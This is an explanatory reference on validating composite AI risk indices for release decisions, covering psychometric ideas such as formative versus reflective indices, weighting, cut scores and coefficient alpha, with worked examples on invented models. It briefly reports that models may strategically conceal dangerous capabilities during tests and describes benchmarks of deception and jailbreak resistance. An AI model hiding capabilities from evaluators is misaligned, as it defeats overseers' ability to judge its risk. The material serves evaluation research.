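# Validating composite indices of AI risk indicators before using them for release decisions

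## Risk indices and the release decisions they inform

A composite index of AI risk is one number that evaluators compute, by a fixed rule, from many separate test results about an AI model. One test may check whether the model can break into a computer system, another whether it lies when a user pressures it, and another whether it answers a request for help with a weapon. A single number makes models easy to compare and trends easy to plot, but it is much harder to determine what a difference of ten points means, or whether a low number is a good reason to release a model. Validation is the work of answering these two questions. Its methods, applied here to AI models, come mostly from psychometrics, the field that studies examinations, personality questionnaires and other tests of people.

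### From a table of results to one number

A risk index is calculated from a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each item. An item is a single task or prompt, which evaluators usually score 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The invented table below covers five AI models and six items. The "skill" items are tasks that need a dangerous skill, and 1 means the model completed the task. In the "choice" items, the model has a harmful tool and a harmless one, and 1 means it picked the harmful one. The "request" items are harmful requests from a user, and 1 means the model refused.

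| AI model | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Choice 1 | Choice 2 | Request 1 | Request 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Before a response can be scored 1 or 0, someone has to decide what counts as a pass. HarmBench is a public set of 400 prompts that try to draw harmful behavior out of a model. In the version analyzed in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), two language models rate each response on a five-point rubric, and the item's score is the average of the two ratings. Stewart and colleagues counted only a unanimous perfect rating as a pass, so a response that one judge marked down by a single point failed, just as full compliance with the request did. A looser rule would give different results from the same responses.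 *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (a benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule) and found that 166 of them, or 79%, rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, so in the rest an insult can count the same as a recipe for a toxin.

The evaluator next has to orient the items so that a higher index always means more danger, as it does in this reference's examples. A 1 on either request item means less danger, so the evaluator flips those two columns, replacing each score *s* with 1 − *s*. If the evaluator added up each row without doing this, model A would get 4, the highest total in the table, and model B would get 0. Flipping the columns changes the totals to 2 for A, 2 for B, 3 for C, 5 for D and 1 for E.

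Rescaling puts everything on a common range. With six pass/fail items, evaluators can divide the total by six and multiply by 100, which gives A and B 33.3, C 50, D 83.3 and E 16.7. When indicators use different scales, evaluators often subtract the lowest value and divide by the difference between the highest and lowest. A harmfulness rating of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If "lowest" and "highest" refer to the AI models tested so far rather than the ends of the scale, adding a new model can change the other models' scores. For example, if the observed ratings run from 2 to 4, a model rated 3 gets 0.5. If a new model is then rated 5, the first model's score drops to (3 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 0.33, although its rating is still 3.

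Then the evaluator weights the indicators and adds them up. In general form, the index of an AI model is

100 × (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ),

where each *s* is a score between 0 and 1 that points toward danger, each *w* is a weight, and the weights sum to 1. A plain average is also a weighting, with every *w* equal to 1/*n*. It only looks like the absence of a choice. The next table compares it with two alternatives, which give half of the total weight to one kind of item and a quarter to each of the other two.

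| AI model | Equal weights | Skill items count half | Request items count half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.3 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| B | 33.3 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| C | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| D | 83.3 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| E | 16.7 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Suppose now that a developer holds back any model that scores above a cut score of 40, the value of the index at which the decision changes. With equal weights, the developer releases both A and B. Changing only the weights can change that decision. The developer holds back only A if skills count for half the index, and only B if requests count for half.

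### The basic vocabulary

An indicator is any score that enters the index. It may be a single item, as in the table, or the result of a whole benchmark with hundreds of items. The construct is the attribute that a score is designed to measure, such as "ability to help with a biological attack" or "willingness to deceive". Nobody observes a construct directly, but an analyst can fit a statistical model to the table of results. This report calls it a "measurement model" to distinguish it from the AI models. From the pattern of passes and fails, the analyst infers a latent variable, which is an unobserved quantity on which the AI models differ. Fitting the model does not settle whether the latent variable is the intended construct, and much of the dispute about safety benchmarks is about that question.

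Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores, within a given pool of AI models, that is not measurement error. The five equally weighted scores above have a variance of about 511. If 128 of that came from chance, such as the wording of a prompt or the randomness in a language model's choice of words, the reliability would be 1 − 128/511, or about 0.75. Validity concerns what the score means. A highly reliable index can still be a poor measure of risk, for example if it actually measures the length of a model's answers.

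### Can do, tends to do, and what stands in the way

Models A and B have the same index, even though A has both dangerous skills but refuses both harmful requests, while B has neither skill but accepts both requests. Their indices are equal because the index counts dangerous skills and accepted requests in a single sum.

Capability is what an AI model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. Safeguard strength is how well refusal training, filters and similar measures stop it from doing what a user asks. Scale AI's *PropensityBench* is based on the difference between capability and propensity, which Scale AI calls "can-do" and "would-do". It places a model in a simulated high-stakes situation with both dangerous and safe tools, applies pressure and records which tools the model uses. The choice items in the table use a smaller version of that design.

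The line between propensity and safeguard is less clear. Stewart and colleagues describe refusal as a disposition that training has put into the model, but developers also cite it when asked what prevents misuse. For a release decision, it helps to ask what happens to each indicator after release. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) discuss open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They point out that malicious users can remove such a model's safety features by further training, and that even harmless further training can weaken them. An index that lets strong safeguards offset strong capabilities is therefore accurate only while the safeguards stay in place. Model A's refusals may not survive its release, and if both are lost, its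 equally weighted index rises from 33.3 to 66.7, well above the cut score of 40.

Capability scores can also mix ability with willingness. A model that refuses to attempt a capability task scores 0, the same as a model that tried and failed. Scale AI says models may also strategically conceal risky capabilities during a test.

### Indices in use

HELM Safety, a benchmark suite from Stanford University, evaluates language models on five benchmarks and reports a single normalized mean. Four of the five measure roughly whether a model declines harmful requests. Stewart and colleagues found three of these four nearly saturated, which means that almost every AI model passes almost every item: mean pass rates lay between 0.92 and 0.94, against 0.67 for HarmBench. The Choice 2 column in the table above is the extreme case. All five models score 0 on it, so it takes up a sixth of the weight and separates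 nobody. An equal average over a suite like this one is, in practice, far more sensitive to some components than to others. (The same audit found that one latent variable does not account for the HarmBench results either, which is a matter for the section on item response theory.)

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, publishes a number that it does call a Risk Index. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, it averages six tests and ranks models on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Sorting the six by the distinction above is revealing:

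- Three concern propensity. MASK tests how easily pressure makes a model state falsehoods on purpose, Machiavelli looks for strategic deception in text-based scenarios, and TextQuests Harm counts harmful actions in text adventure games.
- Agent Red Teaming concerns safeguards: it measures how well a model withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its refusals.
- The refusal set of the Virology Capabilities Test measures how useful a model is in answering dual-use biology questions. A model can do well here, in the sense of a low score, because it declines or because it does not know.
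- The last compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on very hard academic questions. Overconfidence may well be a hazard, though hardly of the same sort as help with a virus.

So the index mostly measures behavior and includes very little about dangerous capability, although the newsletter once calls it the "risk capabilities index". When the dashboard launched in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average, 33.6. That average could come from six scores of 33.6 or from one score of 100 and five of about 20, and the difference would matter a good deal to anyone deciding on a release.

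*10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* (2025) summarizes the first quarterly report from Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. It covers models from 15 developers and gives a separate Risk Index for each of four domains: cyber offense, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Within each domain, the platform also gives separate Capability and Safety Scores. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety, a pattern that a single combined score would have hidden. Over a year, the highest Risk Index on record rose by 31% in cyber offense and by 50% in loss of control, but these figures are hard to interpret because the summary gives no formula for the index. Percentage changes depend on where the scale has its zero. A rise from 20 to 30 is 50%,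 but if 20 points were added to every score, the same 10-point rise would be 25%, even though every ranking and gap would stay the same.

Version 2.0 of the platform came out on July 19, 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. According to the headline of an August update, risk indices rose "severalfold" as several models crossed a key threshold. Comparing scores across versions is valid only if the scoring rule stayed the same or someone recomputed the old scores under the new rule.

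Indices also serve as inputs to other indices. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists both HELM Safety and the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks among the indicators of its company-level index, so any ambiguity in their scores carries over into that index. Some indices also sort what they rate into categories. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* builds on an earlier index of 57 specialized AI tools for biology, which placed 13 in a Red band of high concern and 15 in an Amber band that calls for case-by-case follow-up. Color bands bring an index close to a decision rule, since each boundary works as a cut score. RAND seems aware of the danger in that. It plans a calculator that developers can use to rate their own tools, and says that the result will not function as a safety certificate.

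### How developers decide

Large AI developers mostly assess risk one domain at a time. Their published safety policies rely on capability thresholds, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines as levels at which a specific capability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve such policies in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its members' practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). According to that report, the usual domains are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and autonomous AI research. The report leaves out tests of safeguards and alignment, so it covers capabilities separately from the measures that limit them. Government evaluators take a similar approach. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends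 Report* presents capabilities by domain and discusses the strength of safeguards separately.

Two decisions from September 2026 show developers judging each risk domain separately, so that a good result in one domain does not cancel the verdict in another. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. The same month, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

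Z.AI's November 2026 framework with Concordia AI also uses thresholds, which determine decisions about release and access. Tse and colleagues adopt "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings in cyber offense, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. To judge how likely and how severe a harm would be, they consider the environment in which the model will run, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could absorb the damage. Test results mainly provide evidence about what the model would enable. Tse and colleagues also want the triggers for concern before release to be lower for open-weight models than for models behind a company's own interface, because a developer cannot recall open weights.

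Developers differ in how much they rely on quantitative measures when making release decisions. According to METR, xAI and Magic rely on quantitative benchmarks more than most developers do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticizes company frameworks for still sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve frameworks, found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decision. A validated index with a published cut score could appeal to such critics because it would at least give outsiders something to hold a company to.

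Composite scores also matter inside the companies, because a verdict on one domain usually draws on several tests, which somebody has to combine by formula or by judgment. The Frontier Model Forum describes one common shortcut, the relative capability assessment, in which evaluators check whether a new model scores consistently lower on, say, biology benchmarks than a model they have already assessed, and infer its relative risk from that. This inference is valid only if the scores mean the same thing for both models. Every difficulty with the six-item table can therefore also arise within a single domain, on a smaller scale. A later section discusses how to combine the domains themselves.

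### Validating a reading of the score

Michael Kane, a psychometrician, argued in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) that investigators validate a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use, rather than the test itself. The investigator first writes down the inferences that lead from the test performance to the decision, then looks for the weakest one.

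For the five invented models, the chain would have four links. The 1s and 0s have to record correctly what each model did. The six items have to represent the much larger set that the evaluators could have written, so that another six would give about the same index. Performance on the items has to indicate how a model behaves outside the test. And the cut score of 40 has to be a sensible threshold for stopping a release, given the harm from releasing a dangerous model and the benefits lost by holding back a harmless one. Strong evidence for one link doesn't support the next. For example, a developer could establish beyond doubt that the index is reliable across sets of items without learning anything about harm in the world.

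Inferring real-world harm from test results is probably the least secure step at present. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. When they combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of how often dangerous requests occur in real use, systems with similar scores differed by an order of magnitude in implied risk. The second International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), states that "benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk".

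Denny Borsboom and colleagues (2004), on whose work Stewart and colleagues build their audit, take a stricter view than Kane. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. This condition is demanding and useful for a score that claims to measure one attribute. It is less useful for an index that is openly a mixture of attributes, as the Center for AI Safety's six tests appear to be, because no single attribute causes the differences in its scores. Kane's approach covers both cases, but it requires the investigator to say what the score is for.

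Specifying the claim that a score is meant to support is worth the effort before anyone runs a factor analysis. "Model B scored 33.3 on these six items" needs almost no defense, while "Model B is no more dangerous than model A" needs much more, and the table already provides evidence against it. "Model B is safe to release" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which harm, which users or which form of release. A testable claim would be that an AI model that scores below 40 on this index, with its present safeguards and available only through the developer's own interface, gives a person without specialist training no more help toward a biological weapon than the models already on the market.

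## Whether an index has to measure one thing

Most composite indices combine several kinds of harm rather than measuring just one, such as help toward a biological weapon. Whether that is a defect depends on how the indicators relate to the total. In a reflective index, one construct causes all the indicators, so they should rise and fall together. In a formative index, the indicators jointly define the total and need not have anything in common. Weak correlations between indicators would therefore undermine a reflective index but may not be a problem for a formative one, so an evaluator has to settle which kind an index is before testing it.

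### Two directions of dependence

In a reflective index, each indicator has its own equation:

*x*ⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*θ* + *e*ⱼ

Here *x*ⱼ is an AI model's score on indicator *j*, *θ* is its standing on the construct, and *e*ⱼ is whatever else affects the score, including chance. The factor loading *λ*ⱼ is how much the score rises when *θ* rises by one unit. A set of hacking tasks would fit this pattern if skill at finding software flaws determined whether models passed each one.

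A formative index has a single equation, for the total:

*C* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ = Σ *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

The standard example is socioeconomic status, which sociologists compute from income, education and occupation. *On the Nature and Direction of Relationships Between Constructs and Measures* (Edwards and Bagozzi, 2000) discusses it at length. Higher income raises a person's status rather than resulting from it. Some writers add a residual to the equation for the construct to account for the parts that the indicators miss. An index that evaluators compute by a fixed rule has no residual, because the rule defines the total.

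The reflective equation restricts how the indicators can correlate, while the formative equation is compatible with any correlations. Suppose that evaluators standardize three reflective indicators, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1, and that the loadings are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If the error terms are unrelated, the correlation between any two indicators is the product of their loadings, which gives 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Correlations near zero would rule out a construct that strongly affects all three.

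An index isn't necessarily formative just because its indicators don't correlate. Edwards and Bagozzi warn that correlations allow only tentative conclusions, since flawed reflective indicators can break the expected pattern and formative ones can match it by coincidence. *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* (Edwards, 2011) says more bluntly that researchers who find low correlations and then declare their measures formative may just have written bad reflective items. The warning applies to safety indices too, because after an index fails a test, it is easy to claim that it was never meant to measure one thing.

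Dropping an indicator also affects reflective and formative indices differently. Reflective indicators are interchangeable in principle, so an evaluator who drops one hacking task out of twenty loses some precision but still measures the same skill. Dropping an indicator from a formative index, such as the chemistry tests from a weapons index, changes what the index measures.

Interventions give the most direct evidence of whether an index is reflective or formative. In *Formative and Reflective Models*, Stenner, Burdick and Stone cite a rule from the statistics of causal inference, "no causation without manipulation", and argue that no evidence matters more to a construct's definition than the causal relation between it and its indicators. If a developer raises the underlying trait *θ* by one unit, every reflective indicator should rise by its loading. If the developer instead teaches the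 model the answer to one task, that task's score rises but *θ* and the other scores don't change. In a formative index, changing one indicator by *δ* changes the total by *w*ⱼ*δ*, the other indicators need not change, and the total can change only through an indicator.

Psychologists can seldom change an attribute in people to see whether a test score changes with it, so they often rely on what Edwards and Bagozzi call mental experiments, in which they imagine a change in the construct and ask whether the score would follow. AI developers can run the actual experiment by training two versions of a model, one with virology papers in its training data and one without, and seeing which scores differ. Borsboom (2003), in his dissertation *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, grants that precise experimental control over an attribute would be the strongest possible evidence for a test's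 validity, but he declines to make it part of the definition of measurement.

### The case against formative measurement

In his paper with Bagozzi, Edwards treated formative measurement as potentially viable, but by 2011 he had concluded that researchers should abandon it. He argued in part that a cause must be distinct from its effect. If a construct is only the sum of its indicators, they are parts of it and cannot be its causes. Users of a fixed-rule index lose little by accepting this, since they need only claim that a pass on a chemistry task adds to the total.

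His complaint about ambiguity is harder to shrug off. Imagine a questionnaire that asks a manager for a single rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness. Most survey designers would split the question into three. If they then added up the three answers, Edwards argues, the ambiguity would return. Knowing the weights is not enough to resolve it, because the spread of the scores matters as well. With two indicators, the variance of the total is

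V(*C*) = *w*₁²V(*x*₁) + *w*₂²V(*x*₂) + 2*w*₁*w*₂Cov(*x*₁, *x*₂).

Suppose two uncorrelated indicators each have a weight of 0.5, and their standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.1. They contribute 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225 and 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025 to the index's variance, so the first accounts for 90% of it. The first indicator therefore decides most of the ranking, even though the weights are equal.

Edwards also objects that the formative equation treats every score as free of error, which is false for AI tests. A biology score from twenty prompts is a noisy estimate of what a model can do, and adding it to other scores doesn't remove its error.

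Edwards proposes adding a reflective layer beneath the index, in which several indicators estimate each component and only the components enter the total. For an index of biology and cyber skills, a simplified version would be *C* = *w*₁*θ*₁ + *w*₂*θ*₂, with a separate set of tasks to estimate each *θ*. If the total is only a label for its components, he would drop it and study the components side by side. Large AI developers do roughly that when they judge each risk domain separately.

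### The argument for one construct, premise by premise

Many critics of composite safety scores go further and hold that a score has to measure one construct before anyone bases a decision on it. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A release decision reads the total as an amount of one attribute, such as dangerousness.
2. That reading is correct only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.
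3. No such attribute stands behind a mixture of unrelated hazards.
4. Two AI models with equal totals therefore need not pose equal risk, and a cut score that treats them alike is unjustified.

A developer could answer that the index only serves as a trigger, for example for another round of testing. Stewart and colleagues partly accept this, writing that a sum over separate behaviors can still rank overall safety, which is enough for some purposes, although it cannot show that one model is safer than another on any particular attribute. Cizek (2016), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, likewise separates the evidence for what a score means from the evidence for using it in a certain way. But using a cut score still means treating any two AI models with the same total alike, and a developer who denies that the total is an amount of anything needs another reason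 to do that.

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) makes validity conditional on the attribute existing and causing the scores. A chapter of Borsboom's dissertation, based on the manuscript of that article, explains why he thinks this condition is necessary. Scientists measure length, blood pressure and intelligence by methods that have almost nothing in common, but the methods all rest on the assumption that the attribute affects the result somewhere in the chain of events that leads to the reading. If the attribute does not exist, there is nothing to measure, and if it has no effect on the score, the score measures something else or nothing.

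An index can meet this condition without being unidimensional, that is, without being explained by one latent variable plus independent noise. Borsboom points out that unidimensionality follows only if the attribute is the *sole* cause of variation in the indicators, and he thinks psychometricians have given that assumption unreasonable weight. A hacking test whose scores also depend on a model's persistence over long tasks could meet the condition but fail a test for a single factor. *Rethinking psychological measurement validity* builds on Borsboom's view and adds the requirement that the causal relationship be "of sufficient strength". That addition seems right for release decisions, because a score that dangerous skill affects only slightly would be of little use.

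*Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* (Hathcoat, 2013) explains that Kane's argument-based approach does not require the attribute to exist, only evidence that matches how ambitious the interpretation is. Borsboom finds this puzzling because he cannot see what the question of validity would be about if nothing in reality corresponds to the attribute.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as "measuring". A household's monthly spending is the sum of its rent, food and bus fares. No underlying attribute called "spending" causes the rent, but two households with equal totals have still spent equal amounts. Borsboom could refuse to call this measurement of an underlying attribute, and the total would be just as useful to a bank considering a loan. The sum is legitimate because its parts share a unit, and most risk indices lack a common unit. So Kane's weaker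 demand is enough to justify a formative index in principle, but the developer then has to explain why a point of biology score and a point of hacking score belong in the same sum.

Sometimes a mixture of indicators determines an attribute instead of reflecting one. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, argue that the two-way split is too simple. They separate composite indicators, which only make up a total, from causal indicators, which have a conceptual unity and affect a latent variable. Skill at acquiring, growing and stabilizing a pathogen might be causal indicators in this sense, because these different skills could together determine one real quantity, a novice's chance of producing a usable agent with the model's help. Bollen (2011), in *Evaluating Effect, Composite, and Causal Indicators in Structural Equation Models*, holds that validity matters most for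 causal indicators and less for composites.

Checking such a claim requires outside data. Edwards notes that analysts cannot estimate the weights of a formative latent variable from its indicators alone, however many there are, and need at least two reflective measures of the variable itself or of its consequences. For the pathogen example, these might be two independent trials of how far novices get with the model's help. Weights that best predict financial losses from hacking would differ from weights that best predict deaths, even with identical test scores, so what an index with fitted weights measures depends partly on the outcome the analyst chose.

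**Do equal totals fail to mean equal risk?** Not if the total is an expected harm. If *p*ⱼ is the expected number of incidents of type *j* after release and *s*ⱼ is their average severity, the expected harm is

E(*H*) = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*s*ₙ.

When risk is defined as severity times likelihood, summing is the right way to combine hazards, because expected values add whether or not the hazards are related. Yu and colleagues recommend this definition to designers of safety benchmarks.

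However, the validity of such an index depends entirely on its weights. Suppose model X scores 0.6 on biology and 0.2 on hacking, and model Y the reverse. With equal weights, both have an index of 40 out of 100. Now suppose that every 0.1 on the biology test adds 10 units of expected harm a year and every 0.1 on the hacking test adds 2. Then X has an expected harm of 60 + 4 = 64 and Y of 20 + 12 = 32. Weights in the ratio 5 to 1 would have given X an index of 53.3 and Y 26.7, which matches the two-to-one ratio of their expected harms. The original index was wrong because of its weights, not because it combined two constructs.

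This defense also assumes that harm rises linearly with the score, so that a move from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much harm as a move from 0.8 to 0.9. That is doubtful where an attack needs every step to succeed. Evaluators also rarely have the figures for severity. Of the 36 benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review that distinguish levels of severity, only 14 justify the levels by earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. A rough conversion into a common unit is possible. Yu and colleagues converted benchmark failure rates into money and estimated an annual liability of about $10,000 for a medium-sized platform.

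So the argument succeeds against an index that adds up several hazards with weights nobody has defended, as many current indices do. It does not establish that every index has to measure one construct.

### Hard cases

In an index that combines biology troubleshooting and cyber exploitation, the two scores will probably correlate well, because newer and larger AI models tend to do better at both. This does not make it a reflective index of danger, since the likelier common cause is general capability, which also raises scores on harmless tests. If a developer removed virology papers from the training data, the biology score would probably drop while the cyber score stayed about the same, which a single construct behind both could not explain. The index is defensible as a sum of expected harms, with a reflective set of tasks inside each domain.

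Ten variants of one exploit task pose the opposite problem. Their scores correlate strongly, an evaluator can drop any of them without loss, and coefficient alpha, a common measure of how consistent items are with each other, would be high. The set may be sound as a reflective index, but the construct it measures is only the ability to carry out that one exploit. If a developer trained the model to refuse or fail the exploit, all ten scores would fall, but the rest of the model's hacking ability could remain. The set distorts a formative index more. In a plain average of these ten items, one biology task and one chemistry task, the exploit has 83% of the weight, so an AI model that passes only the exploit variants scores 83 out of 100, while one that passes only the biology and chemistry tasks scores 17.

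A sum may be the wrong rule for combining propensity with capability. A model causes harm on its own initiative only if it has both the skill to do it and a tendency to choose it. If either is zero, the harm is zero too, a property that a product has and a sum lacks. The next table gives the average scores of the invented models A to E on the three kinds of item, where 1 is always the most dangerous score.

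| AI model | Skills | Harmful choices | Accepted requests | Average of skills and choices | Product of skills and choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The average gives A and C the same score, while the product separates them. Misuse works differently, because a malicious user supplies the intention and the model only has to be skilled and willing to comply. A formula that covers both routes would add two products, skills × choices and skills × accepted requests. Model B accepts every harmful request but can fulfill none, so it would score 0, which seems more accurate than its 33.3 on the equally weighted index.

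Products also have weaknesses. Model A's zero for harmful choices comes from only two items. A model that picked the harmful tool 77% of the time would still choose the harmless one both times in about one in twenty attempts, yet a zero on this factor gives Model A a perfect product score. A product also needs a scale on which zero means none. If evaluators rescale skills so that the weakest model tested so far gets 0, that model's product is 0 however dangerous it is. Multiplying a factor by a weight doesn't change the ranking, because doubling one factor doubles every model's product. An evaluator who wants skill to matter more has to raise it to a power.

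### Defending the list and the weights

People who rank countries have long used totals that nobody takes to measure a single attribute. The standard manual is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). In its procedure, the builder first states what the index covers and why, then chooses indicators, handles missing data, puts scores on a common scale, and weights and aggregates them. The builder then does uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, varying those choices to see how far the results move. The statistical relationships among the indicators still matter, partly because two indicators that always rise together may count the same thing twice.

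The AI Pluralism Index belongs to this second tradition. It scores the governance practices of AI producers, not the risk of their models, and a higher score is better. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2026) defines pluralism as the degree to which affected people can shape an AI system's objectives, data practices, safeguards and deployment. Four pillars each make up a quarter of the score: participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. A company may publish good documentation but give outsiders no say, and that would not be evidence against the index. The protocol includes recomputing the rankings with one pillar left out at a time and with different weights, then comparing them using Kendall's *τ*, a coefficient that is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other.

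The scores depend heavily on how missing evidence is treated. In the pilot, OpenAI scored 0.32 on the indicators that had evidence, about 40% of the list, and Anthropic scored 0.20 on about 28%. Mushkani defines a lower bound that counts every unknown as 0 and an upper bound that counts it as 1. If coverage is about the same in all four pillars, these bounds are 0.13 and 0.73 for OpenAI and 0.06 and 0.78 for Anthropic. The 0.12 gap between the two companies' scores is small compared with the width of either interval.

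For models A to E, an evaluator can examine every possible weighting at once. Let *w*ₛ, *w*꜀ and *w*ᵣ be the weights of skills, choices and requests, which sum to 1. On a scale from 0 to 100, A's index is 100*w*ₛ, B's is 100*w*ᵣ, C's is always 50, D's is 100 − 50*w*꜀ and E's is 50*w*꜀. With a cut score of 40, the developer holds back C and D under any weights. It holds back A only if skills have more than 40% of the weight, B only if requests have more than 40%, and E only if choices have more than 80%.

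If every combination of weights is equally likely, the developer holds back A in 36% of cases, B in 36% and E in 4%. If reviewers agree that each kind of item deserves at least a fifth of the weight, E passes in every case, and the developer holds back A and B in 25% of cases each. A decision-maker can use these figures to see which verdicts depend on the test results and which on the weights. The figures don't show which weights are right, and they don't cover any hazard the builders forgot to list.

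The table below sorts the main checks by type of index. Low correlations between items refute a reflective reading only if the scores vary enough and the items are precise enough for a correlation to appear.

| Check | Reflective index | Formative index |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations between indicators, including coefficient alpha | Low values refute the reading | Low values are no objection; very high ones may reveal double counting |
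| Tests for a single factor | Apply to the whole index | Apply only inside a component that claims to measure one thing |
| Dropping an indicator | The ranking should barely change, apart from noise | The meaning changes, so the list of hazards needs a defense |
| Changing one ability through training | All indicators should move | Only the component concerned has to move |
| Weights | Loadings can supply them | Severity and likelihood have to justify them |
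| Sensitivity analysis of weights and aggregation rule | Useful | Essential |
| Estimating chance error | Needed for the total | Needed for each component and for the total |

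## Reliability of the total score

Reflective and formative indices both need an estimate of chance error, because an AI model that takes the same test twice seldom gets exactly the same score. Classical test theory, the oldest statistical account of that error, requires little more than the table of results, but people often treat its best-known statistic, coefficient alpha, as proof of things it cannot show.

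### True score and error

Classical test theory splits an observed score into two parts:

*X* = *T* + *E*

The true score *T* is the average an AI model would get over endless repetitions of the same test procedure, and the error *E* is the deviation on one occasion. The theory assumes that errors average zero and are unrelated to true scores, so the variances add: V(*X*) = V(*T*) + V(*E*). Reliability is the true share of the total:

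reliability = V(*T*)/V(*X*) = 1 − V(*E*)/V(*X*)

Solving for the error and taking the square root gives the standard error of measurement (SEM), which is the typical size of the error in index points:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

The equally weighted scores of the invented models A to E have a variance of 511, so their standard deviation (SD) is 22.6. With a reliability of 0.75, the standard error of measurement (SEM) is 22.6 × √0.25 = 11.3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 SEMs either way, so model A's score of 33.3 is compatible with a true score from about 11 to 55, and the cut score of 40 is well inside that range. The difference between two models' scores includes the error in both, so its standard error is larger, at √2 × 11.3 = 16.0 points. Model C's lead of 16.7 points over A is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

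A model's "true" score may not reflect what the model can do. If a model conceals a dangerous skill in every test, its true score is low and its error is small. A small error therefore doesn't make a score valid, but low reliability does limit validity. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40, which can correlate at most √0.40 ≈ 0.63 with a perfectly measured outcome.

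### Coefficient alpha and KR-20

Nobody can repeat a test endlessly, but a test with many items already contains many small repetitions, and alpha uses these to estimate reliability from a single run. The derivation is short. For *k* items with variances *σ*ᵢ², the variance of the total is the sum of the item variances plus all the covariances between items. There are *k*(*k* − 1) covariances if each pair counts twice, so the average covariance is

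(V(*X*) − Σ*σ*ᵢ²) / (*k*(*k* − 1)).

If the errors on different items are unrelated, items can covary only through their true scores. If, in addition, all items have the same true score apart from a constant, the average covariance equals the true variance of one item, and the true variance of the total is *k*² times as large. Dividing by V(*X*) gives

*α* = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − Σ*σ*ᵢ²/V(*X*)).

If a proportion *p* of the AI models pass a pass/fail item, the item's variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Substituting these variances into the formula for alpha gives the Kuder–Richardson formula 20 (KR-20).

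In the six-item table, with the request items flipped, five items have a *p* of 0.4 or 0.6, which gives each a variance of 0.24. The sixth, Choice 2, has a variance of 0, so the item variances sum to 1.20. The totals 2, 2, 3, 5 and 1 have a variance of 1.84, so KR-20 is 6/5 × (1 − 1.20/1.84) = 0.42.

That is far below the 0.75 assumed above, but the two figures count different things as error. The 0.75 allowed only for chance. KR-20 treats everything that an item does not share with the others as error, including the difference between having a dangerous skill and accepting a harmful request. In a formative index that difference is intended, so alpha understates how repeatable the total is. (Five AI models are also far too few for a stable estimate.)

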